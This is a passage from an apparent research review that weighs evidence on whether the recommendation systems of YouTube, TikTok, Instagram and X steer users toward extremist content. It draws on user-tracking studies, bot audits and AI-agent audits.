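The researchers classified channels using lists from earlier studies, journalists and groups that monitor extremism. Their 290 extremist channels, which represent extreme content in this study, include white supremacist, white identitarian and Alt-right channels, such as David Duke's. Another 322 "alternative" channels try to make discredited views respectable by presenting them as marginalised. Joe Rogan's channel, the most prominent of these, accounted for 26 percent of the time people spent on alternative channels. A third list contains 127 mainstream news channels. All other channels count as "other", which may include extremist channels that the lists missed.

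### A small audience, mostly of subscribers

Of the participants, 6.1 percent watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 15.4 percent watched at least one from an alternative channel. Extremist channels accounted for 0.51 percent of all video views. About seven people, or 0.6 percent of participants, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels, so the detailed figures on extremist viewing depend heavily on a few viewers.

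The heavy viewers tended to have expressed hostility to women in a survey two years earlier. Chen and colleagues estimated that a person with the lowest hostility score would spend about five seconds a week on extremist channels and one with the highest score 51 minutes, though the uncertainty range for the second figure is seven minutes to almost six hours. The attitudes came before the recorded viewing, but YouTube might have helped form them before 2018.

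The extension could not access participants' subscription lists, so the researchers inferred subscriptions from the button on each video page, which reads "subscribed" if the viewer follows the channel. The table compares participants who subscribed to at least one extremist channel with everyone else. The first row is an estimate based on the study's other figures.

| | Subscribers to an extremist channel | Everyone else |
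|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | about 3% | about 97% |
| Share of recommendations to extremist channels | 44.7% | 55.3% |
| Share of such recommendations followed | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| Share of views of extremist videos | 84.7% | 15.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that non-subscribers rarely saw or followed recommendations to extremist channels. This is true of the typical non-subscriber, and the average subscriber received about 25 times as many. But non-subscribers are so numerous that, as a group, they still received more than half of these recommendations.

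Non-subscribers also seem to have clicked on recommended extremist videos almost as readily as subscribers did. Subscribers received 44.7 percent of these recommendations and made 49.0 percent of the clicks, a difference within the margin of error. Non-subscribers therefore watched few extremist videos partly because YouTube seldom suggested them, and not only because they ignored the suggestions. For alternative channels the gap is clear, as subscribers to such channels received 53.1 percent of the recommendations and made 67.2 percent of the clicks.

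Some of these non-subscribers were probably not newcomers. They may have subscribed to alternative channels, or to an extremist channel whose videos they did not open during the study, so the extension never recorded the channel's subscribe button.

### Personalisation that the viewer has asked for

YouTube suggestions based on a subscription are personalised, but they use data the viewer supplied on purpose, whereas a watch history builds up as the viewer watches. If someone subscribes to a white-nationalist channel and YouTube then suggests its latest video beside a football clip, the suggestion leads them back to a channel they chose. Removing the suggestion would reduce their exposure only if they did not open the channel's page instead.

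This defence has limits. Subscribers to the channel being watched accounted for 54.7 percent of extremist views. Another 30 percent came from people who subscribed to a different extremist channel but not to the one they were watching. A subscription also covers a channel's future videos, even if they become more extreme. And the viewer may first have found the channel through a recommendation, perhaps years earlier.

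Subscribers usually have a matching watch history, so Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the subscription or the history prompted a suggestion. The counterfactual bots provide a small test of the subscription's effect. Subscribing them to a heavy far-right viewer's favourite channels hardly changed the results.

Subscribers also did not reach extremist videos mainly through recommendations. They made 85 percent of the views but only half of the clicks on recommendations, so they must often have arrived by other routes, such as channel pages and links on other sites.

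### Counting rabbit holes

The suggestions people saw depended heavily on the video they were watching. Beside extremist videos, 41.1 percent of suggestions led to extremist channels and another 13.2 percent to alternative ones. Beside alternative videos, 47.9 percent led to alternative channels but only about 2.4 percent to extremist ones. Mainstream news and other videos made up 96.4 percent of all viewing. Suggestions of either kind were very rare beside these videos, and people almost never followed the ones that appeared.

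To count "rabbit holes", Chen and colleagues set four conditions and applied them one after another.

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It took them to a more extreme class of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
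| They did not subscribe to any channel of that class | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The participants made about 1.1 million video visits, so roughly 110 visits met all four conditions. About 20 of those, made by 1 percent of participants, were to extremist videos.

The share of participants is the better measure of the risk. If someone follows one such recommendation, subscribes and then watches 500 more videos from the channel, only the first visit counts, because the later ones don't meet the conditions about subscription. One percent of people in about five months is low, but not negligible on a site that most American adults use.

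The count is probably also too low, and the researchers call it a lower bound. Alternative and extremist channels received about 3.5 percent of all views, so the followed recommendations in the table's first row account for only about one in twenty views of these channels. Yet people had another YouTube video open just before at least a third of extremist views. Some may have used a playlist or a link to a channel, but others probably clicked on recommendations that the extension failed to record. The extension also recorded only the suggestions beside videos, not those on the homepage, where the bot audits found the largest effect of history.

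### Twenty clicks in a real account

In *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) asked people in the autumn of 2020 to log in to their own YouTube accounts and follow recommendations without choosing which ones to click. According to the team's Brookings summary, *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, each of the 527 participants started from a video picked at random from a set of 25, then clicked 20 times on the suggestion in a fixed position, such as always the third. A browser plug-in recorded the full list of recommendations at every step.

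This design holds the seed video and the clicking rule constant on average, so any consistent difference in what liberals and conservatives were recommended should come from the data YouTube had on them. By the last five steps, conservatives saw slightly more conservative videos and liberals slightly more liberal ones. The difference was statistically significant but very small, and the range of views in the suggestions narrowed very little.

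In a larger shift, participants of all political leanings drifted toward moderately conservative videos. Because everyone shared this drift, it suggests an effect of the non-personalised part of the system. The team could not tell whether YouTube favoured such videos or had more of them.

The researchers also found that 14 of the 527 people, or just under 3 percent, ended up with an extreme and narrow set of suggestions. "Extreme" means more liberal or more conservative than 95 percent of all the recommendations in the study. This relative measure is much looser than a category such as white nationalism. No one followed the same paths using a browser with no history, so some of the 14 might have ended up with those suggestions regardless of what data YouTube had on them.

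The published version, *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,639 participants and changes one of the working paper's conclusions. Some participants again clicked according to a fixed rule, while others clicked on whatever interested them most. Republicans saw somewhat more conservative suggestions than other participants only when they could choose what to click. The small gap that the working paper had attributed to the algorithm did not appear under the fixed rule.

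This is probably because the current video strongly predicted the next suggestions in both groups, and only the latest two videos mattered much. A Republican who picks a conservative video gets the suggestions that go with that video. Two people can therefore get different recommendations even if YouTube uses no personal data about either, because their clicks take them to different parts of the recommendation graph.

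An average on a left–right scale can still hide an effect on a particular subject. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, used the fixed-rule design with 361 people around the 2020 election. Those who most doubted the election's legitimacy received about eight more videos about election fraud than those who doubted it least, out of roughly 410 suggestions each, a difference of 2 percentage points. Some of these videos endorsed Donald Trump's claims and others reported them neutrally.

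Because the seeds and rules were random, this is fairly good evidence that personal data affected exposure to the topic. Subscriptions may explain part of the effect, because sceptics may already have followed channels that began to cover fraud that autumn. The researchers did not control for subscriptions.

### Routes into far-right videos

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of real viewing. It analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, using earlier data from the Nielsen panel that later supplied histories for the counterfactual bots. Its channel labels come from Horta Ribeiro's and Ledwich's teams. Its far-right category includes Alt-right and white identitarian channels, so it is much closer to the extremist class used by Chen and colleagues than to the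 "far right" of the bot experiment.

An estimated 335,000 Americans watched a far-right video in an average month. The group whose political viewing was mainly far-right shrank slightly after peaking in late 2016, but the share of all viewing time spent on far-right videos rose from 0.17 to 0.30 percent.

The panel data do not show what YouTube recommended, so the researchers looked at the page each person had visited just before a video. The shares, in percent, were:

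| Page before the video | Far-right videos | Centrist videos | Left-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another website | 41.3 | 40.2 | 33.7 |
| Another YouTube video | 35.8 | 32.0 | 40.1 |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| Channel page | 6.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Search | 6.4 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Other | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

People reached far-right videos in much the same ways as other videos. They came to them from other websites about as often as they came to centrist videos, and from other YouTube videos somewhat less often than they came to left-leaning ones. The clearest difference is that far-right videos got more of their visits from channel pages, which suggests that their viewers more often went straight to a channel they knew.

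Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat only the second row as a sign of recommendations and group the homepage with the other routes. But the homepage consists largely of personalised recommendations. Including it raises the share of far-right views that recommendations might explain from 36 to 44 percent.

Even 44 percent is not a strict upper limit. In the study's preprint, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) point out that people keep several tabs open. If YouTube autoplays a far-right video in a background tab while someone reads the news, the visit may be recorded as coming from the news site. On the other hand, not everyone who goes from one video to the next has clicked on a recommendation.

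*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* says this study found that most viewers of extreme content arrived by direct navigation or external links. That is true only if channel pages and searches count as direct navigation, and the study's figures are for views, not viewers.

The external links do give some evidence of users' tastes. About half of the visits to right-wing or far-right videos from news sites came from right-wing or far-right sites such as Fox News, Breitbart or Infowars. Members of the far-right group were also three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020. Other websites led to 46.6 percent of views of extremist channels, only slightly more than the 41 percent for ordinary channels, but 9.3 percent of views of extremist channels followed a visit to an alternative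 social network such as Gab or 4chan.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested whether far-right videos become more common as a session goes on, as the "rabbit hole" claim predicts. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. This is good evidence against a rapid shift within one session, but it does not rule out a gradual change over months. It also covers only a minority of sessions, since four out of five contained only one video.

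### The missing anonymous viewer

All of these studies measure real users' exposure, which no bot audit can do. But none compares those users with matched viewers who have no history, so the studies cannot show how much of the exposure came from personalised recommendations and how much from non-personalised ones.

The recordings can't show how much personal data contributed to the figure of 41.1 percent for suggestions beside extremist videos. Most of the people watching those videos were subscribers, so the seed and the history were both extreme. If a clean browser had opened the same videos at the same moment, personal data would have added about 6 points if that browser received 35 percent, or about 36 points if it received 5 percent.

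The anonymous crawl of 2019 is not a reliable substitute for the missing figure. In that crawl, 8.55 percent of the video links from Alt-right channels led to Alt-right channels, which would imply a very large effect of history. But the crawl counted only 84 channels as Alt-right, while Chen and colleagues counted 290 as extremist, and with a longer list, more suggestions count as extremist whoever is watching. The two studies also took place a year apart.

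The Nielsen data are also limited to what people clicked and omit what YouTube offered them, which is partly why Hosseinmardi and colleagues later built their counterfactual bots.

### Why blind clicking can mislead

The simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also helps show how far blind clicking can misstate a real person's exposure. For each user, its recommender finds the ten other users with the most similar records and scores each item by how many of those ten have consumed it, giving more weight to closer matches. It then offers the user 20 items at a time. Users who follow their tastes pick each item with a probability proportional to how much it appeals to them.

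In a hypothetical list of 20 recommendations, 4 are extreme. A bot that clicks at random picks an extreme one 20 percent of the time. A person who finds extreme items a tenth as appealing as the others picks one 2.4 percent of the time (0.4 ÷ 16.4), so the bot overstates that person's exposure about eightfold. An enthusiast who finds them five times as appealing picks one 56 percent of the time (20 ÷ 36), so the bot understates the enthusiast's exposure.

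Real users watching ordinary videos almost never followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel. When users were watching extremist videos, such channels made up 54.3 percent of the recommendations they saw but 73.8 percent of those they followed.

The model measures only how many people like an item, not how extreme it is. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that a harmless niche interest such as Japanese carpentry could behave the same way. The simulated users' tastes also never change, so the model cannot represent someone who comes to like extreme videos because the recommender keeps offering them, the process that worries critics most.

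### Recordings made after the changes

A serious objection to this evidence is that Chen's, Brown's and Bisbee's teams all collected their data in 2020, after YouTube had begun demoting borderline videos. Low exposure that year may mean that the changes worked rather than that the earlier system was harmless.

Earlier recommendations may have shaped the habits that Chen and colleagues recorded, including people's subscriptions, just as they may have shaped the histories that the counterfactual bots copied. The people most likely to follow such recommendations might already have done so, which would leave fewer new cases for the study to find. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities.

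The Nielsen panel goes back to 2016. If YouTube had been converting large numbers of people before 2019, the far-right audience should have grown, but it did not, at least on desktop computers. This is the best evidence from real users about the earlier period, though it is indirect. Individual far-right viewers watched more over time. The figures for how people reached far-right videos combine all four years, so they cannot show whether recommendations mattered more at the start.

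Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own to study their effect on attitudes rather than exposure. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on a site that imitated YouTube. In three of the experiments, some participants got three out of four suggestions from the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix. The slanted lists changed what people watched but had little or no effect on their opinions about gun control or the minimum wage. The sessions averaged 23 minutes and the suggestions did not depend on watch history, so the result may not hold for a person who spends years watching extremist channels.

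## TikTok and Instagram, where the feed adapts from the first session

On YouTube, an auditor can keep the same video on screen and change only the viewer's history. This isn't possible on TikTok's For You page or Instagram Reels, a stream of short videos, because the feed plays one video after another and the viewer chooses only when to swipe. Without a seed video, the two-by-two table has a single column, as it did for YouTube's homepage. The row for viewers with no history also applies only briefly, because each recommended video becomes part of the viewer's history within seconds.

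On TikTok, watching some videos and skipping others is enough to change the feed. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, had an automated account in TikTok's phone app watch the cooking videos in its feed and skip everything else. They then gave four new accounts the same history of watching and skipping by replaying the messages the app had sent to TikTok's servers. Although none of the four had searched, liked or followed anything, TikTok offered them all far more cooking videos than it offered three accounts with no history, and about as many as it offered the original account.

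TikTok's feed also adapts quickly. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran bots that rewatched and liked videos on one subject and followed the people who made them. TikTok began to send noticeably more of that subject after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Someone who watches ten videos for half a minute each and skips the rest after two seconds gets through 66 in about seven minutes. Over the whole run, 67 percent of the videos shown to the gaming bots were about gaming.

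Exact figures like these may not stay accurate. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments and found that many results did not replicate, including one on whether watching more than three quarters of a video makes any further difference.

### Finding a feed without a history

The nearest thing to a non-personalised feed is the first batch of videos shown to a new account. To collect more than one batch, auditors usually run a control account that treats every video alike. Kaplan and colleagues used controls that skipped each video within two seconds. Across 200 videos, the controls' feeds were 8.5 percent cooking, 1.5 percent fitness and 1.5 percent sports betting. Other accounts each searched for one of these topics, watched 25 of the results and then watched every matching video in the feed. The chosen topic made up 44.5 percent of the feed for cooking,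 38 percent for fitness and 44.5 percent for sports betting, so the accounts' history raised its share by 36 to 43 percentage points.

These controls are imperfect because TikTok treats a skip as a sign of disinterest, so it may show less of a topic to an account that skips everything than to a truly new one. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem in some of their tests by requesting the next 200 videos from TikTok's servers without reporting whether the account had watched any of them.

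The first batch also makes extreme content hard to measure. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that the videos TikTok recommends become less popular and more niche as it collects data on a user. A new user therefore sees mostly popular videos, much as YouTube accounts did after Chandio and colleagues cleared their histories. If one in 1,000 of those first videos were extreme, an auditor who collected ten videos from each of ten new accounts would have about a 90 percent chance of finding none. Measuring such a low rate would take hundreds of new accounts.

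### Sixty-eight accounts with opinions

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of where TikTok's feed leads users. In September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website from US internet addresses. Each account had one of four polarising topics: the flat earth, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Most also had a stance, where "support" meant believing that the earth is flat, favouring vaccines, accepting climate change or leaning right in US politics, and "oppose" meant the reverse. Cooking served as a neutral topic.

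Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 videos that matched its stance. After waiting a day, it scrolled through the For You page for about an hour a day. A language model, GPT-4.1, labelled each video's topic and stance from its description and an audio transcript. If the video matched the account's interests, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. It skipped anything else after a second or two, including videos on its topic that took the other side.

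The accounts formed three groups:

- 32 accounts trained on both cooking and a polarising topic, which then watched both for 15 days.
- 32 accounts trained only on a polarising topic, which also watched any cooking videos that came up over the 15 days.
- 4 accounts trained on both sides of US politics, which watched both sides for 9 days.

Pecher and colleagues use "drift" to mean a gradual change in the make-up of the feed, and measure it in half-hour blocks. One measure is the share of videos that matched the account's interests. Another compares the polarising topic with cooking, on a scale from 1 (all polarising) to −1 (all cooking). A third compares the stances within a topic, from 1 (all support) to −1 (all oppose).

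### More of the topic, and sometimes less

In the first group, videos of interest soon made up about 70 percent of the feed, but nearly all were about cooking. Retraining the accounts on the polarising topic after three days made little difference.

The second group gave the polarising topics a better chance, and the results varied enormously. The paper's main text and its appendix give different totals for the number of videos on each topic:

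| Topic | Videos in main text | Videos in appendix | Share of all videos in appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 3 | 0.06% |
| Vaccination | 126 | 121 | 1.2% |
| Flat earth | 735 | 472 | 4.7% |
| US politics | 5,117 | 3,010 | 39% |

The appendix may count each distinct video only once, though the paper does not explain the difference. The topics rank in the same order in both sets of figures. Political videos dominated the feed after the first day and continued to do so. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking videos overtook them after five days. Videos about vaccination and climate change almost disappeared.

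Pecher and colleagues call this a "neutralising" effect, but their rules helped to produce it. If 8.5 percent of an ordinary feed is about cooking, as it was for Kaplan's control account, an account that scrolls through 300 videos will see about 25 cooking videos and like every one, which equals all its training on the polarising topic. Climate videos are much rarer, so the account has few chances to signal continued interest in them. A real person with one common interest and one rare one might see the same effect, but a person who cared only about vaccines might not.

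The supply of videos can't be the whole explanation, however. The most common vaccine hashtags had about 22 million uses and the flat-earth ones about 0.6 million, yet the flat-earth accounts received several times as many videos on their topic as the vaccine accounts did on theirs. TikTok may be limiting exposure to some subjects for all users, whatever their history. When the researchers tested their search terms, TikTok often returned a notice that the topic was unavailable, especially for climate change.

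### Stance and extremity

Accounts trained on one side of US politics received mostly videos from that side throughout the 15 days. The system treated left and right about equally. But the four accounts trained on both sides received mainly anti-Trump or left-leaning videos, and their score moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. If the score is the difference between the left and right video counts divided by their sum, the left-leaning share rose from about 85 to 90 percent. Pecher and colleagues suggest political events in January 2026 could explain the tilt. They also cite an audit by Ibrahim and colleagues that found the opposite tilt on TikTok during the 2024 presidential race.

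Two of the other stances, flat-earth belief and opposition to vaccines, count as conspiratorial. On TikTok, accounts trained on flat-earth belief received mostly videos that endorsed it. Accounts trained against vaccines received an average of two vaccine videos in 15 days, too few to show any pattern.

These results don't show whether the feed moved toward more extreme material, because the labels record a video's political side but not its intensity. A feed that went from tax policy to calls for political violence would keep the same score if both came from the right. The audit found a strong move toward the signalled topic for politics and a small move toward one stance in four accounts. It had no untrained account, and most of the accounts also watched cooking videos, a comparison topic, so it cannot show how many flat-earth videos a new user would have received.

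No published TikTok audit appears to compare new and trained accounts on extreme content. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) makes this comparison for party politics, with ten accounts trained to lean left, ten trained to lean right and five with no history. To check the training, the researchers collected the first ten recommended videos and ended the session before any could play. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) looked for far-right content. It trained new accounts by having them follow right-wing parties and conservative news outlets, then compared their feeds in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, which shows how the countries differ but not how the training changed the feeds.

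### From fitness advice to Hitler's speeches

Several tests of Instagram in 2026 did look for extreme content, mostly with far fewer accounts. *Algorithmic Escalation* (Marks, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Combat Antisemitism Movement, describes two new accounts that researchers ran in May. One followed mainstream wellness creators and the other mainstream fitness creators. The researchers used each account for 45 minutes a day on three days and engaged only with ordinary posts.

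The researchers recorded 59 videos from the wellness account and classed 32 percent of them as coded or explicit antisemitism. They classed 24 percent of the fitness account's 71 videos the same way, and all 17 of these appeared on the third day. Some were translations of Hitler's speeches. The "coded" category is broad, since it includes claims that the 11 September attacks were an inside job and that Covid was a hoax.

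These percentages probably overstate how much of the feed was antisemitic. The researchers recorded nothing from the fitness account on the first day, although it must have shown some videos in 45 minutes, so the records apparently leave out many ordinary videos. On the third day they recorded 50 videos, 17 of them coded or explicit. If the account showed 150 videos that day, the share would be 11 percent instead of 34.

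The researchers may also have signalled more interest than they intended. They saved the link to each suspect video, which takes time while the video plays and may require opening the share menu. Kaplan and colleagues avoided TikTok's share button because the system might count a tap on it as interest. If Instagram works similarly, saving the links could have led it to recommend more of the kind of videos the researchers were trying to ignore.

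Marks found that both accounts received some of the same antisemitic videos, despite their different starting points. Instagram may have learned from users' viewing that fans of wellness and fitness also watch the same conspiracy videos, or the videos may have been popular with everyone. A third account that followed gardeners or football clubs could have helped to tell these explanations apart.

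### Searching for "synagogue"

In November 2026 the Nexus Project, which researches antisemitism, reported a faster change in *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026). It described a new account that followed only Instagram's own account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos, the first of which was an AI-generated scene of Jews worshipping the Antichrist. In less than an hour, nearly the whole feed was antisemitic. Dupré (2026), in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, an article for the technology site Futurism, quotes the full report as saying the hour was spent "watching a series of antisemitic Reels". Instagram therefore had much more activity on which to base its recommendations than one neutral search.

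Dupré then ran her own test, described in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (2026), by searching for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism". The results mixed travel videos and celebrations of Jewish culture with hateful memes and conspiracy theories. She tapped on some of the hateful posts and looked through a few of the accounts that shared them, without liking or following anything. Antisemitic posts reached her home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. When she repeated the searches, almost all the results were bigoted or conspiratorial.

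Meta, which owns Instagram, told Futurism that it prohibits such content and is improving its detection of coded language. It objected that creating an account to engage with certain content "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". It had said earlier that the Nexus report contained inaccuracies and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had not changed since 2025.

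Meta's objection is partly fair, because few people spend their first hour on Instagram opening hateful posts. But plenty of people might search for "synagogue", and a shocking video can hold the attention of someone who hates it. The prevalence figure is a weaker reply, because an average over billions of views can stay level while a small number of users' feeds fill with hatred. The figure also depends on which posts Meta counts as violations.

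### Curiosity and preference

In Dupré's test, the account had no history when she made her first search, so history can't explain the hateful posts among the top results. This is evidence that non-personalised results can expose users to extreme content. Everything she saw after her taps was personalised.

But her taps did not mean that she liked Nazism. Her history shows only that she tapped, and a system trained to predict viewing uses other people's behaviour to estimate what she will watch next. If most people who open a hateful video go on to watch more like it, the system will predict the same for the next person who opens it, whether that person is a neo-Nazi or a reporter.

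Instagram might instead have matched the videos by their content, without using anyone else's behaviour. But Dupré's feed also filled with race science, misogyny and revisionist accounts of the American Civil War. These subjects have little in common with a video about a synagogue except, presumably, an audience, which suggests that Instagram had learned to associate them from other users' behaviour. However, Dupré had browsed whole accounts that may have posted on all these subjects, so matching by content could also explain her feed.

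The amount of antisemitic material on the site is another possible cause. The Nexus Project blames Meta's decision in January 2025 to reduce moderation, and says the company stopped demoting posts that its systems rate as likely to break the rules. Meta denies removing any protections specific to antisemitism. The Forward's *Moderation cuts leave most extremist, antisemitic content on Instagram unchecked, ADL finds* reports that Instagram failed to remove 93 percent of the hateful and extremist content that Anti-Defamation League researchers had flagged. If more of this material stays up, Instagram will show more of it to both new and trained accounts, even if its recommender has not changed.

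The tests have no controls that could separate these causes. Separating them would require at least three more accounts: one that searched for the same words and tapped on nothing, one that tapped only on the travel and culture videos, and one that searched for "church" or "mosque" and tapped in the same way as Dupré. Single accounts also vary by chance, and a reporter whose feed stayed harmless would have had much less reason to publish. Dupré had looked up similar terms on a decoy account the week before. If she used the same phone, Meta might have linked the two accounts, a risk Kaplan and colleagues reduced by resetting each device's advertising identifier.

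The tests are still good evidence that an account can reach a feed full of extreme content within an hour without following or liking any of it. They cannot show how often this happens, or whether a person who swiped past the first hateful post would have seen many more.

### Accounts run by AI agents

A scripted bot cannot easily represent someone who is curious about a hateful video but does not enjoy it. Pecher and colleagues used a language model to recognise videos, but the account's response to them was still fixed.

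Morosini and colleagues also let the model decide how to respond to posts. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the 2024 US presidential election, using 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types. GPT-4o read the text of each post with a description of the account's persona, then chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. A committed conservative and a disengaged moderate could therefore respond differently to the same post without the researchers writing a rule for it in advance.

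Each persona had 80 accounts. The researchers left 20 of them unchanged and altered one thing X could see about the others: the age for 20, the apparent gender for 20 and the location for 20. All 80 kept the same instructions, so the comparison measures

effect of a signal = average outcome with the altered profile − average outcome with the original profile

for one persona at a time. With real users, age and behaviour change together. A scripted audit that gives its "older" bots different clicking rules has the same problem.

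Altering the profiles made little difference on average across all personas. Two of 18 effects were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. Within single personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant before correction, about twice as many as expected by chance. The effects went in different directions, so they largely cancelled out in the average. Morosini and colleagues treat the results for single personas as exploratory because each cell had only 20 accounts.

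The experiment varied who the viewer appeared to be but not what they had watched, so it does not show the effect of an extreme history. None of the 14 personas was an extremist, and it measured toxicity, polarisation, political content and the author's reach. Researchers could use the method to improve on the Instagram tests by giving dozens of agents the same four searches but different personas, such as architecture students, worried Jewish parents and people who enjoy hateful memes. If all their feeds filled with antisemitism, the cause could not be that the personas liked hateful content.

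*AutoLike* (2025) uses an agent that learns by trial and error which actions push a new TikTok feed toward a chosen subject. The method helps show how far a feed can be pushed, but most viewers don't steer their feeds so persistently.

Using agents creates other problems. Morosini and colleagues told GPT-4o to take at least one action for every five posts, which a bored person would not do. Timing would be a bigger problem on TikTok or Instagram. On X, the time an agent spent on a post depended on how long the model took to process it. In a video feed, that delay would count as watch time, so an agent that took ten seconds to reject a neo-Nazi video would signal interest in it. Pecher and colleagues reduced this delay by choosing a faster transcription model, so their accounts could skip a video soon after it began.

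## Feeds without personal ranking on X and under European law

Auditors of TikTok and Instagram have no lasting feed without a history to use as a baseline. Some platforms let users switch off "the algorithm", which sounds like an easy way to get one, and European law now requires the largest platforms to offer something of the kind. But people use the phrase for three different feeds:

| Feed | What determines the posts | Data about the viewer |
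|---|---|---|
| Chronological | The accounts the user follows, newest post first | The list of followed accounts |
| Popular | What people in general watch or like, often within one country or language | None |
| Item-based | The video or post on screen | None |

The popular and item-based feeds are non-personalised, but the chronological feed is still personalised because it depends on whom the user follows. Two people who open it at the same moment may see no posts in common, and someone who follows a white-nationalist account will keep receiving its posts. Most of the experimental evidence concerns chronological feeds, so it shows what happens when a platform stops ranking posts, rather than when it stops using personal data.

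### X's two feeds

X (Twitter until July 2023) has a ranked feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used the code that X published in 2025 to trace how it assembles the For You feed. X first gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from accounts that its models associate with the user's interests. It ranks them by how it expects the user to respond. It also removes posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe.

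Compared with Following, For You therefore adds strangers' posts, favours posts likely to get a reaction, and uses the user's own history. Comparing the two feeds measures the total effect of these changes, and the published code does not allow anyone to separate their individual effects. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released, and the parts that filter and rank posts are among the hardest to inspect.

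### Angrier posts in the ranked feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) compared the feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants then rated all of these tweets in random order.

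The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would place the average ranked tweet above about 59 percent of the chronological ones, and a difference of 0.75 above about 77 percent. Participants liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones.

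The researchers also simulated a third feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 collected. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in X's ranked feed, though mostly because fewer came from the other political side. This feed was just as personalised as X's, so the hostility depended partly on what the ranking selected for.

Milli and colleagues measured hostile and partisan content, not extremism. Their measures might therefore miss a calmly worded argument for a white ethnostate, even though an angry tweet about a budget vote would score high.

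### Who gains from the ranking

Morosini and colleagues also compared the two feeds in their audit with AI agents. Toxic posts, meaning abusive ones, made up 3.9 percent of Following and about 5.4 percent of For You, a relative increase of 39 percent. Polarising posts, which set social groups against each other in a moral conflict, made up 14 percent of Following and about 18.5 percent of For You, a relative increase of 32 percent. Neither category is the same as extremism. For example, an obscene insult about a film can count as toxic.

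Right-leaning posts were also 22 percent more common in For You for left-leaning accounts and 24 percent more common for right-leaning ones. Because the two increases were similar, the researchers think X was promoting such posts to everyone rather than matching them to each account's politics. Toxic posts, by contrast, increased by 80 percent for left-leaning accounts but did not change significantly for right-leaning ones.

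Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a similar tilt in the feeds of real users in 2023. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4 percent of the political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3 percent in the ranked one. Among Republicans and independents, the figures were 52.4 and 54.2 percent. The ranking raised the conservative share by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the two groups' chronological feeds differed by 47 points, so whom users followed mattered far more than the ranking.

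*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalyses the tweets that Milli and colleagues collected and offers an explanation for the tilt. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed, but they lost this advantage once the analysis controlled for how agitating their posts were, whether the accounts were verified, and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had replied to or reposted them. The results are correlations, but they suggest that X rewarded a style of posting and attention from Musk more than a political position.

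The same analysis shows that the ranked feed was in some ways less personal than the chronological one. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, 94 saw Musk's posts in their chronological feeds and 179 saw them in their ranked feeds. The ranked feeds showed posts from about half as many accounts, and participants on opposite sides of politics had more of those accounts in common. A chronological feed is a poor substitute for the anonymous viewer in the YouTube audits, because switching to it can make what people see depend more on their own choices.

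### Switching the ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether the feeds changed people's views. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the experiment. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The switch had no detectable effect on party loyalty or on dislike of the other party. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not produce a comparable change in the opposite direction.

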